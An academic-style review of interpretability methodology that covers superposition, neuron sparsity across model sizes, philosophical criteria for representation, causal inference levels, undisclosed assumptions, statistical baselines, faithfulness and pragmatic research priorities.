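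Researchers also disagree about where superposition might occur. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in networks that are well trained and close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that compression is more useful in the stream because it has far fewer dimensions than the neurons that write to it. Compression everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more capacity than the compression saved. Linsefors also cites a method called VPD, which identified fewer active components than neurons in a model's MLPs. If the neurons were in superposition, one would expect more components than neurons.

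Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the opposite premise, that each neuron contributes to several features and that its contribution depends on context. They also describe a problem that would remain even if every neuron had a single function. Parts of a network communicate through a residual stream with limited capacity, so the directions they use overlap. A neuron's output can overlap strongly with the weights of a later neuron even though the two are never active together. The weights then suggest a functional connection that the network does not use. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Tracing subcircuits on actual inputs, as the Goodfire study did, is less prone to this error than inferring roles from the weights alone.

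### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figures all come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, the study found how many neurons the model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply:

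| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are compatible with Arora and colleagues' 200-neuron circuits for verb agreement, which had to preserve only the preference between two verb forms on simple sentences, with every other neuron held at its average. Here the model had to keep nearly all of its ability to predict ordinary text, with the other neurons set to zero. A limit of 2.9% is also stricter for larger models, because their loss starts lower. The results show that a complete account of a single prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one has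 a clear role, but not that individual neurons are harder to understand in larger models.

The figure for Goodfire's own model also looks less impressive when it covers the whole layer. Besides the experts that the router selects, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. With its neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai reduced the share to 12% for the same rise in loss by ranking all the active neurons together.

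In mixture-of-experts models, neurons may seem selective partly because the router has already sorted their inputs. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study did not run this test on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

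### Neurons on unfamiliar text

The texts researchers use also limit what they can learn about a neuron's role. If one strong activation in 1,000 belongs to a rare mode, a random sample of 1,000 strong activations has a 37% chance of missing it. A sample of any size will miss a mode that appears only on a kind of text the corpus does not include.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this objection to the Goodfire work and lists texts that would make a harder test: patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Unexpected behaviour in such cases is a large part of why people want to interpret models at all.

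The agents can write text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in the corpus, but this only partly answers the objection. They write from an existing description, so they are likely to produce stronger examples of a known mode rather than discover a new one. The post proposes judging an explanation of the model's internal parts by whether it predicts the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts better than reading the prompts does.

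## Criteria proposed beyond causal and functional role

Researchers can know what activates a unit, which later parts of the network use it, and what happens when they change it, but still disagree about what it represents. They can also disagree about whether their experiments identified the right unit. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed further criteria to settle such disagreements.

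### Harding's three criteria for representation

Machine learning researchers often call any activations between a network's input and output a "representation", but philosophers usually expect more. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that the word has become empty because it now covers anything that plays a causal part in the processing.

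Yetman sets out three stricter criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. A pattern of activations represents a property, in a given task, if it meets all of them:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input.

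Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board seems to meet all three criteria. Linear probes can read the owner of each disc from it, and changing it changes the predicted moves. After such a change, it represents a different board from the one the actual moves produced, so it misrepresents the game.

Probes test the first criterion and interventions test the second, but not every intervention is good enough. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding argues that repeatedly removing probe directions, the technique behind amnesic probing, can't distinguish the property researchers have in mind from another that is mixed up with it.

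The third criterion is the capacity to misrepresent, which separates representing something from merely correlating with it. A smoke alarm set off by a smoke machine at a concert is in error because its job is to signal fire, whereas the smoke only correlates with fire and cannot be in error. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a test that uses activation patching. If patching in activations from an input that has a property predictably makes the model more likely to attribute that property to an input that lacks it, the activations can misrepresent the property. A unit that meets the use criterion will often pass this test too.

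Yetman rejects the third criterion. Harding defends it by arguing that correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, but success and failure also depend on how the system uses a representation. A driver who keeps to the highways can cross Toronto with a map that shows only the highways correctly, while someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost.

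This objection weakens Harding's reason for the criterion more than the criterion. The highway map meets the criterion because it misrepresents most of Toronto, and the accurate map also meets it because it could have been wrong. Yetman also points out that knowledge represents things but by definition can't be false. That may only be a fact about the word "knowledge", since we would call the same internal state a mistaken belief if it were false.

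Yetman's own account has four conditions. A unit must carry information about a feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable behaviour that is related to the feature and survives small changes in circumstances, and the unit must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Yetman doesn't tie these conditions to a single task, because a map of Toronto should help with any route through the city. This is a useful demand for interpretability research, since a unit used in the same way across several tasks is harder to explain as an accident of one experiment. But all four conditions concern information, causes and functions, so they provide no way to choose between two descriptions of what a unit represents when both fit its behaviour.

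### Dogs and foxes

Suppose a unit in a vision model is active on all 100 pictures of dogs and on 10 of 100 pictures of foxes. It could represent dogs and be wrong about ten foxes, or it could represent "dogs or foxes that look like these ten" and never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates it with a horse that, in poor light, triggers the activation for dogs.

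Measuring information makes the problem worse. Across the 200 pictures, the unit carries 0.76 bits of information about whether a picture shows a dog, and 0.99 bits about whether it shows a dog or one of the ten foxes. Defining a unit's content as whatever activates it always gives the best fit, but then the unit can never be wrong. Harding's third criterion excludes that definition, but it doesn't determine whether the content is "dog", "dog-shaped thing" or "furry animal with a long snout", because the unit could be wrong under any of these definitions.

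The causal chain leading to a unit's activation does not determine which part of the chain the unit represents. For example, a dog reflects light, a camera turns the light into pixels, and the pixels activate the unit. The unit's activation correlates with the dog, the light and the pixels.

Landau and Keren stress that content also depends on what later parts of a system do with a state. If activating the unit makes the model answer "dog" even for the ten foxes, the later layers treat all 110 pictures as dogs. This is good evidence for the simpler reading, but it relies on an output label whose meaning people have already fixed. The parts that take input from a unit in the middle of a language model have no such labels, so researchers would face the same problem for each of them.

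Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s, answer the disjunction problem by appealing to history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. Similarly, a state represents whatever selection gave it the function of indicating or responding to. If selection preserved the unit because responding to dogs was useful, the unit represents dogs, and its responses to foxes are errors however often they occur.

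### Whether training can supply the history

Neural networks have no evolutionary history of this kind, which matters for whether their internal states represent anything. In Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical copy of a person. The copy's internal states have the same causes and effects as the original's, but classical teleosemantics implies that they represent nothing, because no selection shaped them.

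Landau and Keren favour a reply by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. He accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they acquire it as Swampman interacts with the world, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success. On this view, functions can come from learning or design as well as from evolution.

Training fits this description fairly well in simple cases. Suppose the vision model's training pictures include foxes with the correct label. When the unit responds to a fox, it pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and training adjusts the weights to weaken that response. Training strengthens the unit's response to dogs, because that response pushes the model towards the right answer. The unit's responses to the ten foxes are then errors that training failed to remove.

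If the training pictures include no foxes, however, training may have strengthened the unit for responding to dogs, or for responding to a combination of fur and snout that only the dogs in those pictures had. A history of selection cannot distinguish two properties that always occurred together. For the same reason, a sparse autoencoder cannot separate legal subject matter from formal style if the two always occur together in its data.

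Training also preserves information that did not help. For example, networks trained only on past-tense sentences still carried information about tense. To claim that training selected a unit for a role, researchers would have to show that the unit reduced errors during training by performing that role. They could ablate the unit in copies of the network saved at different stages of training and check on which training examples errors increase.

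Even then, they would have to decide which part of the history matters. The neuron that Cammarata traced from the letters "iy" to the phrase "do it yourself" had different uses at different stages of training. In language models, success in early training means predicting text. It is therefore unclear whether training selects a unit for tracking dogs or only for predicting words that appear near "dog". Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

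The main objection to relying on training history is that it makes no difference to what a network does. If a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained model, the two networks would respond identically to every input and intervention, yet on a classical teleosemantic view only the trained one would have content. Researchers can therefore use training history as a standard for calling some activations errors and as a source of roles to look for, but they can't use it to correct a mistaken account of the network's current causes and effects.

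### What observations, interventions and counterfactuals support

Other proposals concern which causal claims an experiment can support. Joshi and colleagues use a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observations support claims about correlation, and interventions support claims about the average effect of a change over a set of prompts. Counterfactual claims concern a single case, for example, whether a model that answered a specific harmful request would have refused if an activation had been different.

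Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 harmful requests, and adding a direction to its activations raises the number to 60. The intervention may have turned 40 answers into refusals and changed nothing else. Or it may have turned 60 answers into refusals while making the model comply with all 20 requests it had refused before. The average effect is the same in both cases, but the effects on individual requests differ.

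One could object that this gap hardly exists for neural networks. An experimenter can run a network twice on the same prompt and change one activation the second time, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment. If the random choices in text generation are the same in both runs, the difference between the outputs is the effect of that change for that prompt.

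The objection is right about a precisely defined change, but researchers usually want to know something less precise, such as whether a head was necessary for an answer. Joshi and colleagues point out that this depends on what else stays fixed. When GPT-2's name movers are missing, other heads make up for most of the loss. Two experiments can therefore give different results that are both correct, because they address different questions. The name movers look almost unnecessary if the experimenter lets the other heads respond, but much more important if those heads are frozen at their original values.

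Joshi and colleagues also argue that researchers can identify only what varies across their inputs and experiments. They give the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method can at best recover their combination.

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that readers could take roughly half the claims to assert more than the evidence supported. Activation patching papers, for instance, said that a component "encodes" something or called a result "the" circuit. The study classified claims by their verbs, so it measures possible misreadings and does not show that half the findings are wrong.

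### An audit of undisclosed assumptions

Every causal conclusion depends on identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which the evidence supports that conclusion and no other. Conclusions from activation patching, for example, depend on the assumption that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Interpreting a sparse autoencoder's latents as the network's own features means assuming that the learned dictionary matches the units the network uses.

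Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state their identification assumptions. They chose ten prominent papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and one person coded them. None had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state any. None included a test that could have falsified its causal claim, though three had a partial check. Five treated a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces behaviour, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and three more did so in part.

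Two people then coded a larger sample of 30 papers and again found none with a section on identification assumptions. They counted 19 papers that substituted a score for stated assumptions under a strict rule for resolving disagreements, and 26 under a permissive one. The 19 included all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction, but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that research on misleading patches has made work on activation patching more careful.

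The larger audit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and so could not have found a section in the body of a paper. They also agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed assumptions (0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The finding about missing sections therefore rests on the ten papers that Lin and Liu selected themselves.

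Researchers may also have tested an assumption even when the section is missing. Lin and Liu name completeness as an assumption behind Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects, and they recorded no falsifiability test in the paper presenting it. But Wang and colleagues had proposed a criterion of completeness, searched for cases where their circuit violated it, and published the failures.

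Lin and Liu recommend a rule that economists already follow. Authors should say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. The main benefit is that other researchers can see which experiment to run next. If papers on subspace patching had routinely listed the absence of dormant pathways as an assumption, someone might have tested it sooner. The rule would not prevent false assumptions, and Lin and Liu recognise that these disclosures could become boilerplate.

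### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analyses tested many locations without allowing for chance. If researchers test 600 locations and accept results that would occur by luck 5% of the time, they should expect about 30 false findings.

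The paper reports a similar result with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activation patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but to avoid being misled by the probe's result, researchers need to compare trained networks with untrained ones.

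Larger models may need such comparisons even more. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible accidental correlations between activations and properties grows with model size. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many reported similarities between different models' representations disappeared.

*Dead Salmons* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first choose the questions that the explanation should answer, the candidate explanations they will consider, and a measure of error. The best explanation *e* has the lowest average error:

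L(*e*) = average over questions *q* of D(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

Here D measures how far apart the two answers are. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case 1 − L in which the questions are swaps and D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

The OR gate with two redundant units, A and B, shows how the choices matter. Suppose three questions have equal weight: what the network does on ordinary inputs, what it does if A is 1 when the input is 0, and what it does if B is 1 when the input is 0.

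| Explanation | Ordinary inputs | A = 1, input 0 | B = 1, input 0 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | right | right | wrong | ⅓ |
| Only B matters | right | wrong | right | ⅓ |
| Either is enough | right | right | right | 0 |

All three explanations have zero error on the first question, but only the last has zero error across all three questions. If researchers considered only explanations with one unit, the lowest possible error would be ⅓. They could tell from this error that something was missing, but two candidates would still tie.

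The paper distinguishes four problems that people often group together. An estimate may vary because the sample is small, every candidate explanation may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or researchers may have measured something other than what they claim. More data helps only with the first problem. When several explanations fit, researchers should report all of them instead of whichever one their method happened to return.

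Researchers should also compare the result with controls, such as a network with random weights, a partly trained network or shuffled labels. These tests need not take much computation. If a probe does better on the trained network than on each of 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If it does as well on one of the random networks, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.10.

The proposal's main weakness is that a comparison can rule out only the alternatives included in it. A comparison with random networks can show that training made a difference, but not that the network learned the proposed mechanism instead of another one. The framework also has no rule for choosing questions, so an author could pick questions and candidates that suit a favoured explanation. The paper acknowledges this and recommends that authors report their choices. It also notes that where an exact explanation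 exists, asking fewer questions can't produce a unique answer, because removing a question never rules out an explanation that fits perfectly. Restricting the candidates can make an answer look unique, so readers should treat any such restriction as an assumption.

### Faithfulness and falsifiability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to match how a network reaches its answers, as well as the answers themselves. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer also closely match the network's.

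An explanation can match a network's steps on ordinary inputs and still be wrong about what causes the output. In the three-unit network with hidden activations (*x*, 0, *x*), the first unit is disconnected from the output. The claim that the network copies this unit to the output still predicts every activation correctly, but an intervention would show that it is false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude this claim with a separate requirement that explanations describe the causal process from input to output without gaps.

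For the red cubes and blue eggs, the two-feature and four-feature descriptions both match the activations exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its own structure, but we can't tell from the match alone which description that would be.

They also require explanations to be falsifiable, so that some possible result would count against them. "This neuron adds 'John' when its activation is negative" could be refuted by a single experiment, whereas "This neuron has something to do with travel" is vague enough to fit almost any result. Falsifiability is a weak requirement, because false explanations can meet it too. Researchers can also keep an explanation after a failed test by blaming something else, such as the choice of variable, so falsifiability helps only if they decide in advance which results would make them give up the explanation.

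### Simplicity and the observer's interests

When several explanations fit, scientists often choose the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect this preference to compression. An equation and a starting position can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions, and understanding the equation is part of understanding the pendulum. They add that compression doesn't always aid understanding, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original file.

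Critics can object that simplicity reflects the observer's interests more than the network's workings. The objection has some force, because what counts as simple depends on the available concepts. For example, labeling Othello discs "mine" and "yours" gave a simpler account of Othello-GPT's activations than labeling them black and white, even though black and white seem the simplest categories to people.

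One reason to prefer restricted explanations, regardless of anyone's interests, is that they are much less likely to fit the data by luck. Suppose each of the twenty images in the example has four possible answers. A description that memorises every image can fit any of the 4²⁰ possible sets of answers, or about a trillion. A description that uses only colour and shape must give the same answer for all images of the same colour and shape, so it can fit only 4⁴ sets, or 256. But this argument works for any small set of rules that researchers fix in advance, even a bizarre one, so it supports limiting the candidates without showing that the true explanation is one that people find simple.

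People's cognitive limits could even lead them to favour a false explanation. *Dead Salmons* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, whereas the neuron circuits for verb agreement in Llama had about 200. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their programme depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. Nobody has shown that this is true of large models.

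Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations depend on the interpreter's concepts and goals. Roughly steering a model requires less precision than guaranteeing its behaviour. Methods that seem neutral also carry assumptions. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are designed to find sparse, linear features. *Dead Salmons* argues that once researchers have fixed the questions, the candidate explanations and the measure of error, it is still an objective fact about the network which explanation does best. An observer's interests can legitimately determine what to ask and how precise the answer should be.

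Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give those interests more weight. They propose that a representation is more like a belief the more accurate, coherent and uniform it is, and the more the model uses it. They also consider how useful the representation is to people, so one that worked like a belief inside the model would not meet their standard if nobody could interpret or measure it. That is reasonable for deciding when it helps to talk about beliefs. It is odd as a test of what a network contains, because the same activations could start to count as a belief once someone built a better measuring tool.

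### Whether prediction and control are enough

If the right explanation depends on people's goals, researchers could judge an explanation by whether it helps achieve them. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in this direction, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. As Joshi and colleagues summarise the approach, researchers choose test tasks on which success would mean progress towards the real goal, then judge methods by their results on them.

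This approach avoids rewarding a method for scores that have little to do with its use, and avoids arguments that make no practical difference. For example, if steering at any of several heads makes a model equally truthful, someone who only wants truthful answers has no reason to care which head the model normally relies on for truthfulness.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is useful only if it carries over to the real one. Suppose a probe scores well at detecting lies on a benchmark where the lies happen to be longer than the true answers. The probe could succeed by detecting length and then fail on short lies. To trust it elsewhere, researchers have to rule out length as an explanation, so they still have to ask what the probe identifies. *Dead Salmons* adds that a practical benchmark, like any other test, can produce false discoveries if it lacks a random baseline.

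Pragmatists can reply that they should use better and more varied benchmarks. That is often the right response, and it can work without a theory of representation. Such benchmarks are hardest to build when the important situations are rare or don't exist yet, because no benchmark can sample them directly.

Anthropic's interpretability team recently made a similar choice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully decomposing networks into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at several levels of abstraction. The stated reasons are practical, such as the need to monitor models whose written reasoning reveals less than it used to, so the change is not evidence that full decomposition is impossible.

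Under the new priorities, researchers also still need to identify causes. Lindsey writes that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what was happening inside a model when it acted, or on which parts of the context led to its decision. These are counterfactual questions about single events. Preventing the behaviour by steering would not by itself reveal what originally caused it.

### The errors that each criterion leaves

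The criteria exclude different mistakes, so meeting one of them is no substitute for meeting another.

| Criterion | Errors it excludes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Information, use and possible misrepresentation | Properties that a probe can decode but the network ignores | Several properties that fit the same activations |
| Selection during training | Treating accidental triggers as part of a unit's content | Properties that always occurred together in training |
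| Matching claims to causal evidence | Treating a correlation as a cause, or an average effect as an account of one case | Rival causes that the available experiments can't separate |
| Disclosed assumptions | Hidden reliance on conditions that nobody has checked | False assumptions that authors state openly |
| Tests against rival hypotheses | Chance findings, and results that untrained networks also give | Rivals that nobody proposed |
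| Faithful intermediate steps | Right answers from wrong steps | Wrong causes that predict the right activations on ordinary inputs |
| Falsifiability | Claims too vague to fail | False claims that nobody has tested well |
| Simplicity | Memorised cases and unnecessary parts | Equally simple rivals, and simple descriptions that merge two variables |
| Prediction and control | Explanations that don't help with the task | Shortcuts that fail in new conditions |

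A mistaken feature can still meet several criteria at once. For example, the latent that merges legal subject matter with formal style could be wrong about a particular document, could beat a random baseline, and is simpler than two separate features. The claim that it represents legal documents is falsifiable, but it would be refuted only if someone tested subject matter and style separately.
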